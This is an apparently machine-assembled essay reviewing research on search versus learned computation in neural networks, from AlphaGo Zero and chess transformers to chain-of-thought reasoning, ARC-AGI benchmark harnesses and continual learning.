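The penalty also depends on which search the network is compared with. In *Accelerating Monte–Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) rewrote AlphaZero's search to explore the tree level by level, which lets the network evaluate positions in large batches. Their version is often more than 40 times faster than AlphaZero's when searching from a single position, and about three times faster when searching from many at once. So the hand-written search that Byrnes took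 as his standard of efficiency used parallel hardware poorly, at least when searching from one position. But programmers fixed that by hand, which fits his view that some algorithms are better written than learned.

Another commenter made the more basic objection that people can't run Monte Carlo tree search in their heads without an enormous penalty either, so it can hardly be essential to general intelligence. Byrnes agreed that human planning isn't much like Monte Carlo tree search. He thought people could learn to follow that procedure, as they can any other, but that their built-in ability is search over generative models. So even if the figure of a million were right, it would show only that a given network is badly suited to some useful computations, not that search over generative models is one of them.

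### Playing strength with and without search

DeepMind gave the final version of AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for each one it loses, so a gap of 2,130 points, taken literally, means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. Search therefore did far more than correct occasional blind spots. Yet the network alone was about as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. The sceptical commenter was right about the size of the gap, but "not very strong" understates the strength of a network that plays at a professional level without looking ahead explicitly.

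AlphaGo Zero's two ratings measure only what search adds during play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated this from what search adds during training. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, two Atari games and a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program:

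| Variant | Where it used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| One-Step | nowhere, though it looked one step ahead to compute its training targets | 46.7% |
| Data | to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Learn | to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Full MuZero | for both, and when playing after training | 100% |

They concluded that planning helps most during learning, partly because it produces better training targets and because better moves lead to more useful experience. Deep search mattered less than one might expect, and looking only two steps ahead worked well even in Go.

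In the comments, Branwen cited this study as evidence about why programs use planning at all. The other commenter read its results as showing that MuZero without search plays 9×9 Go worse than Pachi, a program with the strength of a good amateur. But the full MuZero in this study won only 72% of its games against Pachi, which puts it about 160 Elo points ahead. It could therefore fall behind Pachi by losing much less strength than AlphaGo Zero lost.

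Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to make up for less search. He trained many AlphaZero programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He found that every tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a fifteenfold increase in computation during play, down to a search of a single position. If the same rate held in Go, a program would need roughly 500 times as much training to replace 1,600 simulations per move. That is within the range Branwen was willing to bet on, but the rate comes from small boards and a game with very simple rules, and Jones wanted to see whether other games would behave the same way.

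Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training, and was surprised that training could substitute for search so easily. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move for the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across every position it might face. Training therefore takes more computation, but it only has to be done once.

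Jones's programs had still learned from search. In the data that *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses, he kept the search at 64 positions per move throughout training and varied it only during testing. The exchange rate therefore applies to replacing search at inference time. It doesn't show how strong a program would become if it had never searched, even in training.

### Chess without explicit search

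Memorisation won't work in chess, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. The networks learned to predict the value that Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, had assigned to every legal move in these positions. To play, the largest network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass, and the program picks the move with the highest score without working out what the opponent might reply.

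This network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, but only about 2,300 against other programs. It also solved many hard puzzles. But it didn't match Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which aims more at playing strength than at copying a search program, gives examples of moves a transformer can find in one pass. In one position, a model with about 240 million parameters finds the only move that saves the game and correctly judges the resulting position to be a draw. In another, it finds a long king walk that the grandmaster Nigel Short made famous. A search would need to look many moves ahead to find that the walk works. The network may have recognised a type of position in which such walks succeed, so its choice of move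 doesn't show whether it worked out the consequences.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines whether a chess network looks ahead. It studies the transformer from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero, running without its tree search. The transformer has one position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study the activations for a particular square.

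Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to solve without considering later moves. In a typical puzzle, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then checkmates on a different square. They took the network's activations for one square from a run on a slightly altered board and copied them into a run on the original. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move much more than replacing those for most other squares. The network's choice of first move therefore depended on information about a later move.

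The researchers also found that one attention head moved this information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. When they set only that connection to zero, the odds of the correct move again dropped by an unusually large amount. In positions where Leela rated a single line as best, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is good causal evidence of look-ahead in a network that nobody trained specifically to demonstrate it. But the researchers selected positions where look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often Leela relies on it. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and said they had not tested whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

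*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) partly fills this gap. Cruz found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances, and that it processes more than one sequence of moves. How far it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. Processing more than one sequence is closer to search than following a single one, but a network could still choose between them by a learned preference instead of by comparing the positions they lead to.

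*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela's network rates the right move highest in an intermediate layer but a wrong one highest by the end. The look-ahead mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found still operates in these puzzles, but learned expectations about which moves are usually good override it. The search in the example with moves A and B also began with a strong preference for the wrong move, but that preference lost its influence as the visits accumulated. Leela's network, by contrast, has a fixed number of layers, and nothing guarantees that its look-ahead will determine the final move. The puzzles clearly illustrate why Byrnes's distinction between an algorithm written to search and a network that imitates one matters.

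### How far the results carry beyond games

In most of these examples, the search happened during training instead of during play. If a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero ran some 1.6 trillion simulations to produce its 4.9 million games. Ruoss and colleagues' network never searched, but it learned from a program that did. The results are strong evidence against the claim that a system must search during a game to play well, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it must search while it learns. The second claim is still false for some games, because the most successful methods for Atari games before MuZero learned from experience with no model of the game to search.

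Games are also ideal for replacing search with training. The rules are exact, the result is unambiguous, and the program can play as many practice games as its owners can pay to run. Someone who played ten games of Go a day would take more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. An AI system learning to run companies could not found millions of them and observe the results, and if it practiced in a simulated economy, it would learn the simulation's errors.

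Jones's explanation suggests another limit. Doing the search in advance, during training, makes sense when the system will face similar positions billions of times, but not for a problem that comes up once, such as inventing a particular kind of microscope, unless training on other problems happens to cover it. General intelligence includes solving many such one-time problems, so they provide the strongest case for search at inference time.

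Search doesn't guarantee success with unfamiliar problems either, because a search that relies on a poor model will find plans that work only in that model. Hamrick and colleagues tested trained programs on new mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, and varied how many mazes the programs had seen in training. Planning could make up for small differences between the training and test mazes if the learned model was good enough, but it did not produce strong generalisation by itself.

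## Search written out in text, code and tools

A language model can carry out more sequential steps than it has layers by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes feeds another forward pass that can build on the previous one. A 96-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can carry out about 96,000 dependent steps. Upper layers can also look up activations from earlier passes, but the lowest layer receives only the tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so each pass can send little information back to the lower layers.

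### What added steps allow

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input:

| Growth in written steps | Steps for an input of 1,000 tokens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
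| logarithmic | about 10 | little more, and still not deciding whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| linear | about 1,000 | running any finite-state machine, which reads symbols in order and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in |
| quadratic | about 1,000,000 | deciding whether the route exists |
| polynomial | 1,000 to some fixed power | every problem that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

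The step counts ignore constant factors, and the limits assume that some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true.

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To determine which symbol is under the machine's head, the network has to find the last time the head was at the same position. That position is the sum of the head's moves, but attention computes averages, so position 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/20 at the twentieth. Merrill and Sabharwal pair 3/10 with 1/10 and 3/20 with 1/20, then rescale each pair to a standard length. Both pairs become the same vector, so attention can match them.

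The construction assumes idealised attention and a slightly generalised form of the usual rescaling. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues proved a related result for numbers of fixed precision, showing that written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

So the number of layers doesn't limit how long a language model can search, as Byrnes had partly conceded. But a large search still takes a lot of computation when it's written out, so the model needs good guesses about where to look. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, so experiments must test whether training finds them.

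### Teaching a model to write its steps

In a study of star graphs, models that had to answer immediately could learn to trace at most five links. As a control, Xu and colleagues trained the same models to write down the path from the goal back to the centre, one vertex at a time. After about 20 training updates, all four Qwen models were almost perfect on graphs 20 links deep. The small transformer, with 1.6 million parameters, also solved most of these graphs but failed on those with ten branches.

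This is convincing evidence that depth was the obstacle, because each written vertex takes only one lookup. It is weaker evidence about search, since the researchers supplied the strategy and a model that works backward from the goal of a star graph never has to choose between routes.

In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) taught a model to write out its searches, including mistakes, in a number game called Countdown. Given 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 34, for example, a player might try 6 × 7 = 42, find that neither adding nor subtracting 4 works, go back, and try 4 × 7 = 28, which leads to 28 + 6 = 34. Simple search programs generated the training texts, including many searches that never reached the target. A transformer trained on these texts was about 25 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on correct solutions. After further training that rewarded success,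 the models solved 36% of the problems they had previously failed to solve, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

Lehnert and colleagues (2024) similarly trained Searchformer on records of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It found the best solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles and could do so in fewer steps than the A* program it learned from. But its record of the search grows with every step, and *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) links this growth to its worse performance on harder tasks.

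### What reinforcement learning adds

Current reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning, without anyone specifying a search algorithm. In an early example, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek rewarded a base model for correct answers in the right format, without showing it any worked reasoning. The model's answers became much longer, and it began to recheck its work and abandon unpromising approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

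Some of these habits existed before the reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size the same training on Countdown. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked now and then, improved far more. Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples of these habits, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

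In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when they had a very large number of attempts. In those experiments, reinforcement learning made models quicker to find lines of reasoning they could already produce, but narrowed the range they explored. Developers have since scaled up this training greatly, so the result may not hold for the latest models.

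A chain of thought is also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Achille and Soatto (2025) note in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that models can sometimes get the right answer after writing nothing but dots. The dots give the network more positions to compute in, but because they are all alike, they carry no results back to the lower layers. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that a chain of thought is more trustworthy when the task is too hard for the model to do without one.

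### How systematic the exploration is

A model that tries 6 × 7, finds that it fails and goes back is searching by any ordinary definition. A good search also keeps track of what it has tried and doesn't skip possibilities by accident. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025), Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli found that several leading models searched less well than this, taking invalid steps, exploring the same options repeatedly and drawing conclusions that their own reasoning did not support.

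Such lapses compound as the search gets deeper. A model that misses the right branch 10% of the time at each level of a search tree will reach a solution five levels down 59% of the time, but one 20 levels down only 12% of the time.

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) studied how agents lose track of the state of their world. They built three simulated worlds, in which agents moved objects between rooms, got through locked doors, or called software tools in the right order. After each action, the language model updated a written description of the world, which the researchers compared with the true state. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on.

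In the object-moving world, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had 5 things to track and always failed with 20 or more. A finer scan put the drop at about 14. In 78% of the failed runs near the drop, the description went badly wrong before the agent first attempted an impossible action, and the impossible action never came first. On average, 84% of the description was correct three steps before that action, but only 39% was correct when the agent attempted it. The results were similar in the other two worlds and with GPT-4o mini.

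The order of events suggests that these agents failed because they were planning from a picture of the world that no longer matched its actual state. Agents can lose track of the state even when they write it down, as the transformers trained on STRIPS problems did in their activations. Song and Cai also argue that the sudden drop is evidence against a gradual build-up of errors. That is less convincing, because small changes in accuracy per step have large effects over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 40 steps without error 67% of the time, but at 95% accuracy per step, it does so only 13% of the time.

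They also say that stronger models fail later, but GPT-4o could track about 16 things, fewer than the smaller GPT-4o mini, which could track about 19. None of the models tested was among the strongest available in 2026.

A model trained to look ahead can learn only to appear to do so. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter agent to write a forecast before each action and estimate the chance that its plan would succeed. When they introduced example forecasts only at the end of training, the agent wrote plausible forecasts that had little to do with what happened next. They got better results by first training it on many recorded tasks with summaries of what followed. They then rewarded forecasts that came true and confidence that matched the outcome.

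Llama could improve by copying habits from wrong solutions because the forward model in Countdown is arithmetic, which it already knew. It lacked only the habit of searching. The agent with two billion parameters, by contrast, had to predict the results of web searches and other actions, and it couldn't do that well, so backtracking was of little use to it.

### A language model that writes a generative model

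Instead of searching in its own text, a language model can write a generative model as a computer program and leave the search to other software. Wong and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, did this with probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices and can be run in reverse to find the choices that would explain an observation. One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

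1. A user describes the game in English, and the language model translates the description into a program. Each player is strong or weak with equal probability. A strong player pulls with a force of 4 and a weak one with a force of 3. In a fifth of matches a player is lazy, which halves the force. The greater force wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
2. The user reports that Ann beat Bob. The language model translates this into a condition that every accepted run of the program must meet.
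3. The user asks whether Ann is strong, and the language model translates this into a query.
4. The software runs the program 10,000 times. Ann wins about 5,000 runs, and the software discards the rest. She is strong in about 3,350 of those that remain, so the answer is 67%.
5. The user adds that Bob was lazy in that match. Only about 1,800 runs now meet both conditions, and Ann is strong in about 950 of them, or 53%.

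The answer falls because Bob's laziness partly explains Ann's win. Nobody wrote a rule for this inference, and the same program could answer many other questions, such as who would win a rematch. The language model proposes the generative model, and the sampling software searches through strengths and levels of effort for combinations that fit the observations. Together they search over generative models much as Byrnes described.

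However, the sampler can only consider what the program includes. If Ann won because Bob had hurt his hand, and the program doesn't include injuries, more sampling won't reveal that. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong and colleagues (2025) had the language model write a new program for each situation, using whatever background knowledge seemed relevant. They tested this approach on sports stories with unexpected details. Its judgments were closer to people's than those of the language model alone, with or without a chain of thought. The comparison measures how humanlike the judgments were, which isn't always the same as how good they were.

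### Searching with code and for code

Other systems write a model of an environment and then plan with it. In WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis presented in 2024, a language model writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action. If the program fails to reproduce something the agent has seen, the language model revises it. A conventional planner then uses the program to choose actions.

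In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the rules of a game into code and used Monte Carlo tree search to pick moves. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when Gemini played directly. Such a system avoids the millionfold penalty that Byrnes imagined, because ordinary code runs the tree search at full speed and the network never has to imitate it.

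Language models can also be used to search for programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), language models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method before that, which dated from 1969, needed 49.

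Evolutionary search over programs is decades old, and the language model's contribution is better suggestions. Achille and Soatto give a theoretical account of how much those can matter. A classic result says that one universal program can solve any problem whose solutions can be checked, in a time of at most

*T*(universal) ≤ 2^ℓ × *T*(best)

where *T*(best) is the time the best specialised program would take, and ℓ is the length of that program in bits. A 40-bit program makes the universal one about a trillion times slower. If experience allows the system to describe the same program in 10 bits, for example by reusing parts of earlier solutions, the factor drops to about a thousand. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible saving depends on how much information the training data share with the solution. They conclude that for checkable problems, learning is valuable because it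 saves time.

They also point out that a system with unlimited computing power could solve every such problem by brute force without understanding anything. High accuracy therefore shows little unless one also knows how much computation the search used. Their theory covers only problems whose solutions can be reliably checked. AlphaEvolve can check a solution by counting multiplications, but nobody can quickly test a business plan.

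### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it, he created ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, every task has a different rule, and the only knowledge a test-taker needs is what children typically have before the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count.

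Chollet argued that deep networks do well on inputs close to their training data, but that handling an unfamiliar rule requires building a new program from known parts at inference time. There are too many combinations to try them all, so he expected a neural network to guide the search. His view is close to Byrnes's, except that the search is over programs rather than generative models.

The early results supported Chollet. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten grid operations. When asked directly, GPT-3 solved none, and four years later GPT-4o solved about 5%. But when Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the examples, it solved about half of a public set.

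In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), people would have to update their intuitions about AI. Chollet guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, but he could not inspect how it worked. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the same test and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

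The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a different kind of test in March, made up of small games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the square of the ratio of a good human player's action count to the agent's, capped at 100%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Thinking between actions doesn't count towards the total, so the test penalises trial and error in the game but not in the agent's reasoning.

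Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material when the history became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The two figures in the table, 7.8%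 and 38.3%, are probably not a like-for-like comparison, because the second is nearly five times the first and OpenAI reports a tripling.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a better comparison, because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself in September. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but at the same "high" level Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $41,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights the 99.9%, and a news report by EconoTimes (2026) on 28 October still gives the same pair of scores.

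ARC Prize's description of how Astra played is especially relevant to Byrnes's conjecture. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Opus 5 had already begun translating games into algebra, but on a private set of similar games it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Some of its progress may therefore reflect practice with the format.

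### Whether the model or the software searches

The systems in this section divide the work differently:

| System | What the language model does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic programs | writes the generative model | searches for hidden values that fit |
| WorldCoder | writes and repairs a model of the environment | checks the model and searches for plans |
| AlphaEvolve | suggests changes to programs | tests them and keeps the best |
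| GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | explores, models and plans | keeps and condenses its reasoning |

In the first three, people wrote the search algorithm, and the language model supplies candidates or something to search with. Astra's case is different because a memory doesn't search. The same is true of Futuhi and Sturtevant's system, which combines a small transformer with an external memory. At each step, the transformer reads one block of the memory, carries out the instruction there, writes new blocks and selects the next one to read. The system solved over 99% of new block-stacking problems, and with the memory arranged as a stack, it could search mazes depth-first. But Futuhi and Sturtevant had trained the transformer on each step of procedures they wrote, so it did not discover the searches it carried out.

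They also argue that irrelevant text accumulating in the context makes errors more likely. This is compatible with the benefit Astra got from keeping its reasoning, because the Provider Adapter also condenses long histories. Both results suggest that a model needs its earlier conclusions without the irrelevant text around them.

A harness can also contain the answer. With a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one in a test with Duke University. Chollet therefore objects to harnesses that include knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Some cases fall in between. The vendor of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for a loop in which the model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and a separate program checked and executed its plans. In such a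 system, scripts that the model wrote may do much of the searching.

Byrnes doubted that a network could build much on its own notes if each forward pass had to interpret them afresh. Astra's frozen network builds on its notes well enough to master unfamiliar games, and preserving its reasoning raised its score from about half marks to full marks. This is strong evidence against a low limit on what a transformer can do by writing. But OpenAI doesn't let outsiders read the preserved reasoning, so they can't check how much of it is search and how much is quick recognition.

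The way Astra played looks a lot like what Byrnes thought general intelligence requires, which is finding a compact model that explains the observations and using it to plan. But ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test exploration and modelling, and its scoring penalizes agents that act before they understand. A system that succeeded without any model of the game would be surprising, so the result can't show that every kind of intelligence needs a model. The games also rely only on concepts that young children have, so Astra could explain each game by combining familiar ideas in a new way.

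## Learning and inventing new concepts

The ARC-AGI-3 games require no new concepts, but Byrnes's main worry about transformers was about ideas a model doesn't already have. His example in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* was quantum capacitance, an effect in tiny electronic components whose material has so few free states for electrons that adding charge takes extra energy. He was confident that a future GPT would learn to use this concept properly after reading a lot of text that used it. He doubted that one good explanation in the training data would be enough, and doubted even more that the model could invent the concept.

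He thought a physics student can learn a new concept from a couple of explanations and hardly any examples. She assembles it from models she already has, using the textbook's analogies to choose them. She can discard most wrong versions because they contradict something else she knows about physics, and she can test one candidate after another against the same few known cases. She is therefore learning by search over generative models. Gradient descent, by contrast, only makes the words of the explanation slightly more probable before training continues with the next text.

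### Why new ideas would have to enter the weights

Byrnes thought quick changes in activations could take GPT-3 no more than a couple of steps beyond the concepts people commonly use in the training data. To get further, a thinker has to develop an idea, compress it into a single unit and build the next idea on that unit. A model that writes its idea down has to read the note on the next forward pass, and Byrnes guessed in the comments that the model might need 30 layers just to get back to where it was.

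A reader asked why the other 66 of GPT-3's 96 layers would not be enough to build on the idea. Byrnes agreed that more layers would allow more steps. But he replied that inventing a new gadget might take 500 insights, such as how the parts affect one another and how the device behaves under different conditions, and that many would make sense only after the earlier ones. At 30 layers per insight, a network that had to work through all 500 in one pass would need 15,000 layers. If its weights already contained the first 499, it would need only 30 layers for the last one.

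That arithmetic assumes the worst case, in which every pass has to rebuild the whole chain. An engineer who has written "keep the lens at least 4 mm from the sample" can use the rule without going back over the reasons for it. If a model's notes can state conclusions like this, each pass has to read only the few that bear on the next step. The number of layers is then an obstacle only for insights that can't be used without understanding the earlier ones they build on.

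### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes thinks such insights are common. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. A typical sentence in such a book relates matrices, row operations and elementary matrices, so it means nothing to a reader who knows none of them. The model has to understand the books well enough to write a useful token within one forward pass, and the next pass starts from the same weights. He thinks any notes it writes only add to the text it has to make sense of. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, so after a few weeks the same sentence makes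 sense to her.

Eigenvectors, for example, are vectors that a matrix stretches without turning them off their line. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with a stretch factor of 3. A model that knows arithmetic could follow written instructions for checking this without already knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes accepts this, since a model could likewise emulate a Turing machine without understanding what the machine was doing.

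The difference appears when someone asks for the result of applying the matrix to (1, 1) ten times. Following the recipe takes ten multiplications, whereas anyone with the concept can see that the answer is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times the original vector. But the model could write that shortcut as another recipe. A large enough collection of recipes would be hard to tell apart from understanding, provided the model could still find the right one as the collection grew.

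One of Byrnes's critics in the discussion argues that activations can do the job of weights. A simplified attention layer, without the exponential and the rescaling, shows what this means. For a query *q*, its output is

Σⱼ (*k*ⱼ · *q*) *v*ⱼ = *W* *q*, where *W* = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *k*ⱼᵀ

Each token the model reads adds one term to the matrix *W*, which then acts on later queries just as a trained weight matrix would. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out this equivalence in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). The critic suggests that once a model writes a good explanation of matrices, the activations at its end could hold the concept in a form that later tokens can use immediately. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write analogies that suit its own lower layers, and to try another explanation when one fails.

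The limit on depth remains, because whatever layer 4 stores about a text was computed by only the three layers below it. Byrnes therefore claims that no possible text could explain eigenvectors, within one forward pass, to a model that had not been trained on any linear algebra. The critic agrees that current models would fail this test but thinks such a text might exist for a model in the near future. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment. His claim is very strong, since it covers every text that anyone could write. He supports it by arguing that the concepts build on one another in series, but he doesn't know how many layers each one takes.

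### Learning from context and learning from weights

In experiments with small amounts of new information, models have made better use of a fact after reading it in the prompt than after training on it. One might expect the opposite if understanding has to be in the weights.

Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and Llama on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When a fact had always appeared with the name first, the models could complete it in that order. But when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave Hawthorne's name no higher probability than a random name. Models can answer the reversed question when the statement is in the prompt. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

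Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote texts full of nonsense words, so that the facts could not have been in the model's training data. They might write that femps are more dangerous than glons, then test whether the model could infer that glons are less dangerous than femps. Other tests required syllogisms. In one condition, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the texts, and in the other they put the same texts in its context.

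Overall, the model generalised more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning. It reversed almost all of Berglund and colleagues' invented facts when they were in its context, but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had appeared as completions in training, even where they contradicted the facts. It could still reverse some facts when they belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge.

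These results support Byrnes's view that gradient descent makes poor use of a single explanation. They also count against his view that flexible understanding belongs in the weights and that the context is only a scratchpad. However, composers and danger are familiar concepts, and a model needs only one sentence to learn a new fact about them. None of these experiments required a model to learn one concept before it could learn another, as a student must grasp matrices before eigenvectors.

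### Turning one text into many

In the comments on his 2020 essay, Byrnes imagined a person working with a future GPT. When the model's output hinted at an insight, the person would write 20 paragraphs that relied on it and fine-tune the model on them. He also mentioned fine-tuning a network on its own outputs, adding, "I don't think that would work, but who knows." Researchers have since tried versions of both ideas, using language models to write the training text.

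Lampinen and colleagues put the training texts in the model's context, had it write out what followed from them, and then trained it on those inferences along with the original texts. After that, the model could reverse the invented facts about as well as it could when they were in its context.

Zitong Yang and colleagues (2024) did something similar on a larger scale in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. They used 265 articles and books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. A stronger language model listed the people, things and ideas in each text, then wrote 455 million tokens of new passages about how they were related. Before training, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 39% of multiple-choice questions about the texts without access to them. It scored 38% after training on the originals and 56% after training on the new passages. So Llama could learn from the texts, but only after the stronger model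 had expanded them about 350 times.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let a model write its own training material. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters read a passage, wrote notes on some of its implications, and updated its weights by training on those notes. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kinds of notes that led to the most correct answers.

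| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 32.7% |
| the passage | 33.5% |
| the passage and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| the passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| the model's notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The model had learned to write notes about as useful to it as those of a much stronger model. But when it updated its weights on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it happens because new training overwrites the weights that stored old knowledge, and researchers first noticed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

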